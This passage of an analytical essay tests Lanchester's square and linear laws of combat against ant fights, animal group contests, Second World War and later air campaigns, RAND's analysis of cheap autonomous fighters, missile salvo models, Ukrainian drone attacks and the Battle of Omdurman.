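| *L. paralienus* against *L. neglectus* | *L. paralienus* dead | *L. neglectus* dead | Exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 against 10 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 0.38 |
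| 5 against 10 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 0.14 |
| 5 against 11 | 3.8 | 9.0 | 0.42 |
| 5 against 12 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 0.33 |
| 5 against 13 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 0.33 |
| 5 against 14 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 0.82 |
| 5 against 15 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.50 |

Neither law fits all seven rows. If relative effectiveness is taken from the first row, the square law predicts that 13 *L. neglectus* would lose about two workers while killing 3.2 opponents. They lost nearly ten, close to the linear law's prediction of between eight and nine. But with 14 or 15 workers, *L. neglectus* did far better, and the linear law fails badly. This could be a real threshold, above which the invaders have enough spare workers to gang up on every opponent. It could also be luck, since each row is based on only 25 or 50 *L. paralienus*.

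The size of a fight can affect its outcome even when the numbers are equal, which the basic laws don't predict. Under all of them, the exchange ratio in an even fight depends only on effectiveness, so ten against ten should go the same way as one against one. *Discovering Native Ant Species* tested fire ants against Asian ants at one, three, five and ten a side. One of the Asian species, *Iridomyrmex anceps*, died in higher proportions than the fire ants once the groups grew to five and ten. At ten a side, it lost nearly 75% of its workers within 36 hours, while the fire ants lost only 15%.

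This makes it risky to predict a colony's success from a few workers in a dish. In an earlier study, 90% of Argentine ants died in duels with *L. neglectus*, against 35% of their opponents. *The Native Ant Lasius niger Can Limit the Access to Resources* reports much smaller differences between the species in encounters between colony fragments of about a hundred workers, and suggests that this was because the ants could recruit help. But the fragments also contained queens and brood, so the two experiments differed in more than group size.

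### Open and broken ground

If the larger side gains by surrounding its enemies, obstacles should make numbers matter less. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (Lymbery, Webber and Didham, 2023) tested this first in the video game *Age of Empires II* and then with ants.

Players can choose the soldiers and build the map, though the game's rules do not contain Lanchester's equations. In *Ant warfare* (2023), a popular account of the work, Lymbery and colleagues report that a small army of strong infantry, the Teutonic Knights, could defeat as many as 50 weaker Two-Handed Swordsmen on a featureless map. On a map where water forced the Swordsmen through narrow gaps, nine Knights could defeat as many as 70.

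If the open map follows the square law and nine Knights are an even match for 50 Swordsmen there, each Knight is (50/9)², or about 31, times as effective as a Swordsman. Under the linear law, nine Knights would then be a match for about 280 Swordsmen. The actual figure of 70 corresponds to an exponent on numbers of about 1.7, so the water moved the battle only part of the way from the square law (exponent 2) to the linear law (exponent 1).

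Lymbery and colleagues studied Australian meat ants, which always beat the much smaller Argentine ants in duels. They put 20 meat ants in a plastic container with increasing numbers of Argentine ants, up to 200. Some containers were bare, and others had narrow wooden strips glued to the floor. Fewer meat ants died in the containers with strips.

This result supports the claim that open ground favours numbers and broken ground favours strong fighters, but it does not confirm the square law. The difference between the two arenas suggests that the numbers exponent is higher in the open, but does not show that it is 2 there. Meat ant deaths alone also do not show that the strips worked by preventing encirclement. The ants may have met less often among the obstacles, in which case deaths on both sides should fall and the exchange ratio need not change.

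Not every test has found an effect of terrain. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat* describes fights in open arenas and in tunnels between fire ant colonies of equal total weight but different worker size. For colonies with many small workers, mortality did not differ significantly between the two settings, although these colonies should suffer most when tunnels prevent them from ganging up.

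Invasive ants tend to be small and numerous, and they do especially well on disturbed land, which often has less undergrowth and debris. Lymbery and colleagues suggest applying their result by putting natural debris back, which might help the larger native ants. But disturbance changes much more than the ground surface, so only a field trial could show whether this works.

### Deciding whether to fight

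Researchers cannot stage lethal battles between chimpanzees, so Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002), in *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, played recorded calls to wild chimpanzees and watched how they responded. They used these playback experiments to test a model of the costs and benefits of a contest under the square law. The model predicted when the chimpanzees would be willing to enter a contest. It also implied that, when each side has several animals, chimpanzees in this population should join a fight only if they outnumber their opponents by at least 1.5 to 1.

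In a square-law fight to the finish between equally good fighters, a side that outnumbers its enemy 3 to 2 loses 25% of its members. Under the linear law it loses 67%, and it would need odds of nearly 4 to 1 to lose only 25%. Johnson and MacKay (2015), in *Fight the power*, compare the laws at odds of 3 to 1, where an attacker's chance of dying is 1 in 3 under the linear law and about 1 in 18 under the square law. They argue that raids by many attackers on a few victims were the main form of lethal combat in human evolution. Humans may therefore have evolved an instinct to judge a group's strength by the square of its numbers.

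The chimpanzee results are consistent with this idea but give it little support, because they concern decisions rather than casualties, and an animal that prefers to be on the larger side would behave in much the same way. *Ecological and social factors affect the occurrence and outcomes of intergroup encounters*, a later study of the Kanyawara chimpanzees in Uganda, also found that they were more likely to call back and move towards strangers when they had more males with them. This confirms that numbers matter to the chimpanzees but does not show whether the numbers exponent is 1 or 2.

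Banded mongooses are small African carnivores that live in groups of about 20 adults and fight rival groups. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) analysed 90 contests from 19 years of observations in Uganda for which the winner and the sex, age and weight of the animals were known. The best predictors of victory were how many more males a group had than its rival and how much older its oldest male was than the rival's. The number of males had the stronger effect.

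Total group size predicted victory less well, probably because females rarely take part in the physical fighting. The equations also fitted Kursk better when only the units that fought were counted. The oldest males were usually not the heaviest in their groups but had been in the most contests, so Green and colleagues suspect that their experience helped. But males over about 11 years old seemed to make their groups less likely to win.

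Chimpanzees avoid stronger opponents, but Rayner, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Collective self-assessment in banded mongoose intergroup contests*, found no sign that banded mongooses do. They had records of 633 contests over 21 years, of which 230 turned into physical fights, and 253 of the contests had good enough data for the test. If groups compared themselves with their rivals, a weak group should retreat early from a strong one, so contests with strong winners should turn physical less often. Instead, contests were more likely to turn physical when the losing group had many males, whatever the strength of the winner. The odds rose by about 70% for each standard deviation increase in the loser's number of males.

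Rayner and colleagues conclude that mongooses judge only their own group's strength, perhaps because the drawbacks of assessing a rival during a fight outweigh the benefits. If so, the choice of which fights to enter should distort mongoose records less than records of human battles. But the mongoose records include only the winner of each contest, not a full count of casualties, so they can't be used to estimate the exponent on numbers either.

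### When a large group cannot gather

Larger animal groups usually win contests against smaller ones. Gareta García, van de Waal and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of such contests, in animals including wolves, lions, hyenas and monkeys, in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* (2026). In 25 of the studies, the larger group won more often than expected by chance. Seven showed no effect of size, and in one, on vervet monkeys in South Africa, smaller groups won more often.

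To explain the exception, Gareta García and colleagues measured how widely vervet groups spread out. The smallest of three groups most often covered 20 to 50 metres, and the largest more than 100. In contests among four groups, the less spread-out group was more likely to win. The season and the amount of vegetation had no clear effect. A simple explanation is that monkeys feeding 100 metres away may arrive too late to help, but with so few groups, some other difference between them could be responsible.

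Gareta García and colleagues modeled this. A tree can feed only so many monkeys, so a growing group has to spread over more trees, and the effort of gathering for a fight rises with each additional tree. If the group wins, all its members share the food equally, whether or not they fought, so each monkey's share shrinks as the group grows. A monkey joins the fight only if its expected share is worth more than the effort of getting there. Larger groups still win under most of the conditions they tried, but when trees are small and gathering takes a lot of effort, so few members join that a smaller group can win.

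The effect on the numbers exponent depends on how many more fighters a larger group brings. Suppose a group of 16 brings 4 fighters, a group of 36 brings 6, and the fighters follow the square law. The groups' strengths are then 4² = 16 and 6² = 36, which are proportional to their total sizes, so counting every member would give the linear law. If both groups brought the same number of fighters, the exponent for total group size would be 0. If the larger group brought fewer, the exponent would be negative, and additional members would make a group weaker.

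## Air combat, from the Battle of Britain to autonomous aircraft

Lanchester published the square law in a series of articles on aircraft, and air combat seems to suit its assumptions. Terrain such as a narrow valley can't keep most of a force out of the fight, and a pilot who has shot down one enemy can turn on the next. Air forces also keep good records. They log every sortie (one flight by one aircraft) and soon know how many of their own aircraft have failed to return.

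### The Battle of Britain

In the summer and autumn of 1940, the German air force (the Luftwaffe) sent large formations over southern England, and fighters of the Royal Air Force (RAF) went up to stop them. Ian Johnson and Niall MacKay (2011), in *Lanchester models and the battle of Britain*, fitted a general form of the attrition equations to the daily sorties and losses from 14 August to 30 October. They allowed the two sides to have different exponents. With G for the number of German sorties, the best fit was

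British losses proportional to G^1.2

German losses proportional to G^0.9

Under the square law, each side's losses are proportional to the enemy's numbers. British losses come close to this pattern, but German losses rose with the Germans' own numbers, and neither relationship includes the number of British sorties. *To big wing, or not to big wing, now an answer*, which studies the same battle with a different kind of model, likewise describes Lanchester's model as right about British losses and wrong about German ones.

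By these exponents, the British lost 2.3 times as many aircraft on a day with twice as many German sorties, and the Germans lost 1.9 times as many. The exchange ratio, British losses divided by German, therefore rose by about 23%. Doubling the number of British sorties did not change either side's losses. That result describes the days on which the two sides fought, but it can't hold for every number of sorties, since the RAF would have shot down nothing with no fighters in the air.

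If both exponents were exactly 1, the exchange ratio would be the same on every day, and the battle would follow the linear law. It would resemble a row of duels in which the Germans decided how many duels took place. This is a reasonable picture of an air battle in which one side chooses when to attack and the other has to respond. The real exponents move the result a little in the Germans' favour. Write B for British numbers, and b and g for the two sides' effectiveness:

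dB/dt = -gG^1.2

dG/dt = -bG^0.9

Dividing the first equation by the second gives dB/dG = (g/b) × G^0.3, and integrating gives

bB - (g/1.3) × G^1.3 = constant

The numbers exponent is 1.3 for the Germans and 1 for the British, though in a later recorded talk on air combat MacKay puts the British figure slightly below 1. A side does better to keep its force together if its exponent is above 1 and to split up if it is below 1. At exactly 1, the choice makes no difference.

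The formulas fitted British losses better than German ones, and the first part of the battle better than the second. After 15 September, both sides lost far fewer aircraft per sortie. Johnson and MacKay did not find the link between exchange ratio and force ratio that the square law requires to be significant. According to MacKay, that link accounts for less than 5% of the daily variation in the exchange ratio. A trend in which bigger battles favour the Germans accounts for slightly under 20%, so most of the variation came from something other than aircraft numbers.

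The exponents need to be treated with caution. The RAF sent up more fighters against bigger raids, so British and German sorties tended to rise together, which makes their separate effects hard to distinguish, as at Kursk. The German sortie counts also combine bombers and fighters, which are very different units. *To big wing, or not to big wing, now an answer* recounts Johnson and MacKay's own caveat that they chose the form of their equations for convenience and had no theory behind the exponents. Despite these doubts, the figures show no sign that the RAF would have gained from the square of its numbers.

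### The Big Wing dispute

During the battle, RAF commanders argued over whether fighter squadrons should attack as they arrived or first gather into a "Big Wing" of five or more. Keith Park, who commanded 11 Group in the south-east of England, mostly sent his squadrons up singly or in pairs. Critics thought he was wasting them by committing them piecemeal, which is a mistake under the square law.

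*Safety in Numbers* (MacKay and Price, 2011) traces the argument back to Lanchester. RAF doctrine came from a list of principles of war that the British officer J. F. C. Fuller drew up in 1916, and Fuller's principle of concentration was based on Lanchester's work. Between the wars, the RAF's ideas about fighters moved away from these origins, until both sides in the dispute could appeal to concentration and mean different things by it.

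MacKay and Price conclude that Park was the better follower of Lanchester. He concentrated British resources and gave the enemy few targets, while the Big Wing gave the Germans a mass of fighters to shoot at and did not concentrate British strength over the whole operation. Park did divide his force, but idleness is what weakens a divided force. A squadron that circles over its airfield, waiting for four others to join it while the bombers fly on, is as idle as the French and Spanish van at Trafalgar.

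The loss figures weakly support the same conclusion. British losses relative to German ones were higher when more aircraft fought. At the time, the RAF's figures suggested the opposite because its pilots claimed more victories than they had won. In a crowded fight, three pilots may fire at the same bomber, see it go down and each report a kill in good faith. A lone squadron is less likely to make this mistake. Exaggerated claims therefore made large formations look more effective than they were, and MacKay and Price think this damaged later RAF policy.

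### Other air wars

Other campaigns give results similar to those from the Battle of Britain. The US Air Force theorist John Warden argued in *The Air Campaign* (1989) that the exchange ratio depends very sensitively on the force ratio, relying on an earlier study of the Second World War and Korea. MacKay found no support for this claim in a fuller set of data, according to the University of York's *How far can mathematical models of war and combat be trusted?* York wrote that document to advertise the usefulness of its own research, and it says MacKay's work has demonstrated that the square law does not apply to air power. It would be safer to say that his work has found no evidence that the law does apply.

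MacKay again finds that the square law explains less than 5% of the variation in the exchange ratio for the Pacific air war. The numbers exponent is about 1.3 for the Americans and slightly below 1 for the Japanese. A trend linked to battle size explains about 30%. The Korean figures that Warden used are monthly totals, and MacKay puts little trust in any exponent calculated from them.

Adding fights together hides whatever law they follow. Suppose there is one fight on Monday and five identical ones on Tuesday. Both sides then have five times as many sorties and losses on Tuesday, so the exchange ratio is unchanged. Anyone who saw only the daily totals would conclude that the linear law held. For this reason MacKay thinks that an exponent of 1.3 probably understates the true one. This is a fair point, but it does not reconcile the RAF or Japanese results with the square law, because their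 exponents are below 1.

Better data exist for Rolling Thunder, the American bombing campaign against North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968. The records cover individual engagements, usually with no more than four or five aircraft a side. When the Americans sent more escort fighters, the North Vietnamese tended to lose more aircraft, but sending more bombers had no such effect. When the North Vietnamese sent more fighters, the main effect was to increase their own losses. MacKay concludes that North Vietnam would have done better to send twenty fighters in five groups of four than all together, and to use them to disrupt raids while avoiding a real fight.

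*Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* (Horwood, MacKay and Price, 2014) applies this asymmetry to the defensive use of air power. In MacKay's summary, air combat looks at first like a collection of random duels, which would give the linear law. However, a force attacking ground targets may gain something extra from numbers, while the defenders gain nothing and may even lose by massing. Nobody has established why. One plausible reason is that the attackers have to fly to a known place and are easy to find anyway, whereas a defender's best protection is to arrive unnoticed, which is harder for sixty fighters than for twelve.

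### The Me 262

Planners have nevertheless continued to use the square law for aircraft. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* describes an earlier RAND model of an air war over Taiwan, in which American aircraft have a 27 to 1 advantage in quality but Chinese numbers still determine the outcome. Under the square law, a numerical advantage of a little over 5 to 1 cancels a 27 to 1 advantage in quality.

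RAND returned to the subject in January 2026 with *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), which examines four contests, including quantity against quality. The paper's historical example, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, is the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to enter service. In 1945 it was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller aircraft. Three Mustangs per jet would have been enough to cancel this advantage under the square law, because 3² = 9, compared with nine under the linear law.

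At much longer odds, the two laws agree on the winner. With 15 Mustangs per jet, for example, a jet would have to be 225 times as effective as a Mustang to break even under the square law, and 15 times as effective under the linear law. A jet nine times as effective would lose under both. The Mustangs should win with any numbers exponent above about 0.8, so a victory at such odds would not be evidence that the exponent is 2. The jets' losses are also hard to interpret because Allied pilots shot some down during takeoff or landing, when the jets could not use their speed.

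ScienceBlog gives a modern version of the same sum, with 300 excellent autonomous fighters against 950 cheap ones. The excellent aircraft are again nine times as lethal:

Excellent: 9 × 300² = 810,000

Cheap: 950² = 902,500

The cheap force wins with about 304 aircraft left. It loses 646 to destroy 300, so each of the better fighters destroys about two opponents, not nine. A 9 to 1 advantage in effectiveness produces a 9 to 1 exchange ratio only while the numbers are equal. This matters when an analyst estimates effectiveness from combat records, because the ratio of kills to losses already includes the effect of the forces' relative size.

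According to ScienceBlog, the cheap force wins "every time". This is true under the square law only if the cheap force has more than 900 aircraft. Under the linear law, the 300 better fighters have a strength of 2,700 against the cheap force's 950, and they win with 194 left.

### What cheap aircraft would have to achieve

RAND's argument about AI depends on price. A crewed fighter needs a trained pilot, life support and an ejection seat, which add weight and cost. An autonomous aircraft needs none of them, and an air force could store it for years like a missile. According to figures reported by ScienceBlog, the Chinese J-20, a crewed stealth fighter, would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie.

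For the same money, a buyer therefore gets 4.7 times as many aircraft. Under the square law, the crewed fighter would then have to be 4.7², or about 22, times as effective to break even. Under the linear law, 4.7 times would do. RAND's researchers suggest that the Me 262's advantage of 9 to 1 is probably about the most that one side can achieve against a capable opponent. If so, the choice of law decides whether the cheap fleet is worth buying:

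| Numbers exponent | Effectiveness the crewed fighter needs at equal spending | Cost of a cheap fleet that matches fighters nine times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 22 times | 64% of the fighters' cost |
| 1.3 | 7.5 times | 115% |
| 1 (linear law) | 4.7 times | 191% |

The last column is the number of cheap aircraft needed per fighter (3 under the square law, 9 under the linear law) divided by 4.7. If the fighter has a 9 to 1 advantage, the cheap fleet saves money only when the exponent is above about 1.4. None of MacKay's estimates for the Battle of Britain or the Pacific is that high, although the true exponents may be higher than his estimates. ScienceBlog says that AI could let the side with more aircraft also spend less. That is correct if the square law holds, but the historical evidence for the square law in the air is poor.

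The limit of 9 to 1 is also doubtful, since it comes from one aircraft in the last months of one war, and RAND assumed 27 to 1 in its own model of Taiwan. At that ratio, even under the square law, a cheap fleet would need 5.2 aircraft for each fighter and would cost slightly more than the fighters.

Prices can move the result in either direction. Pilot training and peacetime flying make up much of a crewed fighter's lifetime cost, so leaving them out understates the savings. But a cheap aircraft needs good missiles to threaten a stealth fighter, and those cost the same whatever carries them. ScienceBlog reports that RAND's researchers warned against loading every robot with expensive equipment. The square law strengthens that warning. If improvements triple the price of the cheap aircraft, equal spending buys only 1.6 of them per fighter, and the fighter needs to be only about 2.5 times as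 effective as each one, down from 22 times. The improvements would have to make each robot nine times as effective to compensate.

Another part of the same report casts doubt on the square law's assumption that everyone can find a target. RAND's researchers expect AI to help the side that hides more than the side that searches, through swarms of decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. They argue that combining data from many sensors is so hard that more computing power will not remove the uncertainty. If decoys and stealth keep most of the 950 cheap aircraft searching, their numbers count for less than the sum of squares implies, and the side with fewer and stealthier aircraft gains the most.

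Burdette and colleagues present their work as a preliminary assessment. They recommend that the US military "look for ways" to use AI for mass, deception, decentralised command and protection against cyberattack, but they do not predict that the cheaper swarm will always win.

### Missiles that arrive together

The attrition equations treat fire as a steady stream, which is reasonable for machine guns. Modern warships and aircraft carry a small number of guided missiles and may launch many at once. The defender can shoot some down, and the rest hit within seconds. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy officer who later taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed the salvo model for this kind of fighting between warships.

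Suppose that each Red ship fires m accurate missiles, that each Green ship can intercept d of them, and that it takes h hits to put a Green ship out of action. The number h is called staying power. One volley from R Red ships against G Green ones then causes

Green's losses = (mR - dG) / h

The formula subtracts the missiles Green intercepts from Red's attack, then divides the remainder by the staying power of a Green ship. If the result is negative, Green loses nothing, and Green cannot lose more ships than it has. The same formula gives Red's losses, using Green's missiles and Red's defences.

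In this example, each of 8 Green ships fires 3 missiles and can intercept 3. Each Red ship fires 4 missiles and can intercept 1. Two hits put a ship on either side out of action, and both sides fire at the same moment.

| Red ships | Red missiles that get through | Green ships lost | Green missiles that get through | Red ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24 - 24 = 0 | 0 of 8 | 24 - 6 = 18 | 6 of 6 |
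| 8 | 32 - 24 = 8 | 4 of 8 | 24 - 8 = 16 | 8 of 8 |
| 10 | 40 - 24 = 16 | 8 of 8 | 24 - 10 = 14 | 7 of 10 |
| 12 | 48 - 24 = 24 | 8 of 8 | 24 - 12 = 12 | 6 of 12 |

Six Red ships are all lost without doing any damage, while ten destroy the whole Green force. If 12 Red ships attack in two groups of six, and Green has time to reload between attacks, both groups are lost without sinking a ship. If all 12 attacked together, they would win and half would survive. Under the square law, a small attack is inefficient but always does some damage, whereas in this example an attack of up to 24 missiles does none.

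The square law reappears if nobody can intercept anything. Let Red's missiles and staying power be m₁ and h₁, and Green's m₂ and h₂. In one volley, Green loses a fraction m₁R/(h₂G) of its force and Red loses m₂G/(h₁R). Red loses the smaller fraction if

m₁h₁R² > m₂h₂G²

so fighting strength is again proportional to the square of numbers, and a ship's effectiveness is the number of missiles it fires times the number of hits it takes to stop it. Once interception enters, no single exponent describes the result. Near the point where the defences are just full, a few more attackers matter far more than they would under the square law. Far below that point, they don't matter at all.

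Timing also matters, whereas in Lanchester's equations both sides fire continuously from the start. If the ten Red ships fire first, they put all eight Green ships out of action before Green can fire back, and Red loses no ships instead of seven.

The sharp threshold depends on the assumption that the defences stop every missile up to a fixed number and none after that. Real defences also miss. If they let through one missile in ten, however many arrive, 24 missiles score about two hits and 48 about five. Damage then grows in proportion to the size of the attack, and splitting the attack into small groups does little to reduce it. A small attack that hits nothing may still be useful if it uses up interceptors that the defender cannot replace before the next attack.

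### Drones and interceptors

Recent wars have included many attacks of this kind. Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that cheap, semi-autonomous drones are changing the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East. Whether mass or interception prevails depends partly on how one counts.

Two large Russian attacks on Ukraine in 2025 illustrate the difficulty. On the night of 8 to 9 July, Ukraine's air force reported 728 drones, of which it shot down, jammed or lost track of 711. On the night of 6 to 7 September, it reported 810 drones and stopped 747.

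| Attack | Drones reported | Stopped | Not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 July 2025 | 728 | 711 | 17 (2%) |
| 6–7 September 2025 | 810 | 747 | 63 (8%) |

The second attack was 11% larger, and nearly four times as many drones got past the defences. This would happen if the defences were close to their limit, because most of the additional drones would get through. But two nights cannot establish that they were, because the routes, targets and weather also differed. Many of the drones were decoys, and the figures come from one of the countries at war. The defences stopped more than nine in ten drones on both nights, but 63 got through on the second, and even one can damage a power station.

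Lanchester's laws do not fit these attacks well in any case. A one-way attack drone is lost whether it hits its target or not, and its target is usually a building or a piece of equipment, not the gun or missile battery defending it. The defenders therefore don't get weaker as the attack succeeds, unless they run out of ammunition or the drones attack the air defences first. Without that feedback, the attacker gets no square-law advantage from numbers. It can still exceed the defender's capacity on a particular night, or force the defender to spend more on interceptors than the drones cost.

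The second method becomes less attractive as interceptors get cheaper. At a demonstration in Poland in November 2025, NATO forces tested Merops, an AI-powered system that sends interceptors after drones. If each interceptor destroys at most one drone and half of them miss, the defender needs two interceptors per drone on average, whether 10 drones arrive or 1,000. Losses then follow the linear law, and the side that can build its machines more cheaply has the advantage.

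The attacker still chooses where to strike. Suppose the defender divides 1,000 of these interceptors equally among ten cities, so that each city can stop about 50 drones. If the attacker sends 500 drones, 50 to each city, the defences can stop nearly all of them. If it sends all 500 to one city, about 450 get through, unless interceptors from the other nine can arrive in time.

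## Omdurman: a smaller army with better weapons

At the Battle of Omdurman, in Sudan on 2 September 1898, an army of 25,800 men destroyed one about twice its size and lost fewer than 500. The smaller army was British and Egyptian, under General Herbert Kitchener. The Khalifa Abdullah, ruler of the Mahdist state, commanded the larger one. His state had taken most of Sudan from Egypt in the 1880s.

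Winston Churchill fought at Omdurman as a cavalry officer. His book *The River War* counts 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers on Kitchener's side, with 44 guns and 20 Maxim machine guns. Gunboats on the Nile carried dozens more. The British infantry had magazine rifles that fired 12 rounds a minute, according to Cartwright's *Battle of Omdurman*, and Kitchener's Sudanese battalions had older single-shot rifles. Churchill puts the Mahdists at 52,000. Their main body included 12,000 riflemen, but most of the army carried swords and spears.

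Churchill gives the losses as 482 killed or wounded on Kitchener's side, against 9,700 Mahdists killed and between 10,000 and 16,000 wounded. Other figures differ somewhat, but not enough to affect the argument. Three days after the battle, Kitchener estimated the Mahdist army at 40,000 to 50,000, and according to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, his officers counted 10,600 bodies on the field.

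### What the losses imply

The Mahdists had 52,000 men to Kitchener's 25,800, a ratio of about 2.0. To win, Kitchener's army therefore had to be more than 4.1 times as effective per man under the square law and more than 2.0 times under the linear law.

Its actual advantage was far greater. For each man Kitchener lost, the Mahdists lost between 41 and 53, depending on the number of wounded. (For deaths alone the ratio is about 200 to 1, since EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* gives 48 dead on Kitchener's side. But Cartwright says that Kitchener left the enemy's wounded unattended, so some of those deaths came after the fighting.)

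Under the linear law, the exchange ratio is also the ratio of effectiveness. Under the square law, one can estimate effectiveness from the numbers before and after the battle, using Helmbold's ratio. With the lower figure for the wounded, 32,300 Mahdists and 25,318 of Kitchener's men remained unhurt, which gives

(52,000² - 32,300²) / (25,800² - 25,318²) = 67

| Law | Advantage Kitchener needed | Advantage implied by the losses | Mahdists needed for an even fight |
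|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 4.1 times | 67 to 82 times | 210,000 to 230,000 |
| Linear | 2.0 times | 41 to 53 times | 1.1 to 1.4 million |

Omdurman is therefore not evidence against the square law. The Mahdists' 2 to 1 advantage in numbers is worth only 4 to 1 when squared, and Kitchener's advantage in effectiveness was many times that. The battle can't establish the linear law either, because it supplies only one force ratio and one exchange ratio, and any exponent on numbers will fit them if one chooses the effectiveness to match.

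The estimates of 67 and 41 also assume that all 52,000 Mahdists were fighting throughout the battle. Counting men who never got close enough to strike a blow makes the Mahdists look like worse fighters than they were, so part of Kitchener's apparent advantage in quality came from the Mahdists' inability to get all their men into the fight.

### Fighting at a distance

Kitchener's artillery opened fire across an open plain at 2,800 yards, though dips in the ground later gave Mahdist riflemen good cover. A journalist whom Cartwright quotes saw the infantry begin firing volleys at 2,000 yards. The first Mahdist attack, by about 14,000 men, stopped about 800 yards from the British troops and 300 yards from Kitchener's Sudanese troops, who had older rifles. By then the attackers had more than 2,000 dead and perhaps as many wounded, while Kitchener's infantry had about 150 casualties.

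At those distances men with spears had zero effectiveness, however many there were. More attackers gave the gunners more targets without putting the defenders in more danger. One Mahdist division came over a ridge in a dense mass and met about twenty shells in the first minute. The survivors spread out into thin lines, which was the right response to area fire but did not shorten the distance they had to cross. In a letter printed in The London Gazette's *Battle of Khartum*, General Francis Grenfell, who commanded the British force in Egypt, likewise attributed the low casualties to the destruction of the enemy at long range, before most of Kitchener's troops came under heavy rifle fire.

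Kitchener's men did much worse in close fighting. Fewer than 400 cavalrymen of the 21st Lancers charged what they took to be a small group of Mahdists and found about 2,700, most of them hidden in a dry watercourse. The regiment had 70 men killed or wounded in two minutes. It made up about 1.5% of the army but suffered nearly 15% of the army's losses. The Lancers then dismounted and drove the enemy off with their carbines.

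A better comparison is the Battle of the Atbara, which Kitchener had fought against another Mahdist army five months earlier. The Mahdists had at most 12,000 men there, but they waited in trenches behind a thorn fence, and Kitchener's infantry of nearly 11,000 had to storm the position.

| Battle | Mahdists | Kitchener's killed and wounded | Mahdists killed | Mahdists killed per man Kitchener lost |
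|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atbara, April 1898 | up to 12,000 | 559 | 3,000 | 5 |
| Omdurman, September 1898 | 52,000 | 482 | 9,700 | 20 |

Kitchener lost more men to the smaller army at the Atbara than to the larger one at Omdurman. About 400 of the Atbara casualties came in the five minutes his men took to get through the fence and trenches. He had more British troops at Omdurman, and the battles differed in other ways, but his weapons were broadly the same in both. The distance at which the armies fought probably explains most of the difference in casualties.

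Kitchener's generals understood this and feared a night attack above all. Churchill says that they could not have opened fire beyond 400 yards in the dark. He also reports that Mahdists chasing Kitchener's mounted troops crossed rocky ground at nearly seven miles an hour. At that speed, attackers would be under rifle fire for about ten minutes over the last 2,000 yards by day, but for only two minutes over 400 yards at night. Kitchener says he heard that the Khalifa was considering a night attack, so he sent villagers towards the Mahdist camp with the story that his own army was planning one. The Khalifa stayed where he was and attacked after sunrise.

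### MacKay's target-rich battle

MacKay has a model for battles in which a small, very effective force meets a huge one. He does not mention Omdurman, but his reasoning fits part of what happened there. Let Green be the small force and Red the large one, with R₀ and G₀ for their starting numbers. Early in the battle there are many Reds for every Green. The Greens find targets easily, and they destroy Reds at a rate that depends on how many Reds are in view. The Reds get in one another's way, so the number of Greens they destroy depends only on how many Greens there are to attack:

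dR/dt = -gG × R/R₀

dG/dt = -rG

The second equation does not contain R at all, so doubling the Red army does not make Green's losses any heavier. It can be solved by itself, and putting the result into the first equation gives the solution for Red:

G = G₀ e^(-rt)

R = R₀ exp[ (gG₀ / rR₀) × (e^(-rt) - 1) ]

To see which law this resembles, divide the second equation by the first:

dG/dR = (r/g) × (R₀/R)

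While few Reds have fallen, R₀/R is close to 1, so the ratio of the two loss rates is close to r/g, a constant, as the linear law requires. Even if both sides use aimed fire in the open, as the square law assumes, the early battle follows the linear law because most of the larger side cannot take part.

Suppose that 100 Greens face 1,000 Reds and each Green is 50 times as effective as a Red. With odds of 10 to 1, Green needs an advantage of more than 10 under the linear law and more than 100 under the square law. The ordinary square law therefore gives the battle to Red, with 707 survivors. In MacKay's model, gG₀/rR₀ is 5. When Green has lost half its force, e^(-rt) is ½, and the number of Reds left is

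1,000 × e^(-2.5) = 82

Fifty Greens now face 82 Reds, who are no longer too crowded to fight. MacKay then switches back to the square law, under which Green wins with 49 left. He has to switch because his two equations, if continued indefinitely, would end with no Greens and about seven Reds.

Green's victory depends on when the switch comes. If all the remaining Reds could join the fight before Green had destroyed about 355 Reds, Red would still win. Green's victory also depends on how many Reds can attack each Green at once. MacKay uses the same r as in the square law, which in effect assumes that only one can. If five could, 607 Reds would be left when half the Greens were gone, and Red would win. MacKay warns that Green may lose in the end.

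The model is unnecessary for Omdurman as a whole, since at odds of 2 to 1 the square and linear laws disagree only if the smaller side is between two and four times as effective. It is more useful for the most dangerous part of the day, when Kitchener set off for the city after the first attack failed and a brigade under Hector MacDonald fell behind the rest. Churchill says that its attackers outnumbered it by seven to one. At those odds, the smaller side must be 7 times as effective to match the larger under the linear law, and 49 times under the square law. Nobody knows whether MacDonald's men, mostly Sudanese with the older rifles, were 49 times as effective as the Mahdists. But the Mahdists had to cross open ground to reach the brigade, and most of them never reached it.

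The brigade's Sudanese soldiers fired so wildly that they had barely three rounds each left when the leading Mahdists were about 100 yards away. Churchill thought that the attackers "had only to close" with the brigade to win. At close quarters, their numbers would have begun to count. A British regiment arrived in time, fired about 60 rounds a man and stopped them.

### Three attacks instead of one

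The Khalifa had planned to make better use of his numbers after the first attack, with his reserve of 15,000 striking from one side while up to 20,000 men came down from the hills on the other. The second group had spent the early morning chasing Kitchener's cavalry northwards and came back too late, so MacDonald met the two attacks in turn, moving his battalions from one side of his position to the other.

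Under the square law, attacks by 14,000, 15,000 and 20,000 men in succession have about a third of the strength of the same 49,000 men together:

14² + 15² + 20² = 821, against 49² = 2,401

Churchill believed that MacDonald's position would have been "almost hopeless" if the last two attacks had come at once, but that Kitchener's firepower would have won the battle anyway. Both could be true, because the army could have lost a brigade of four battalions and still won.

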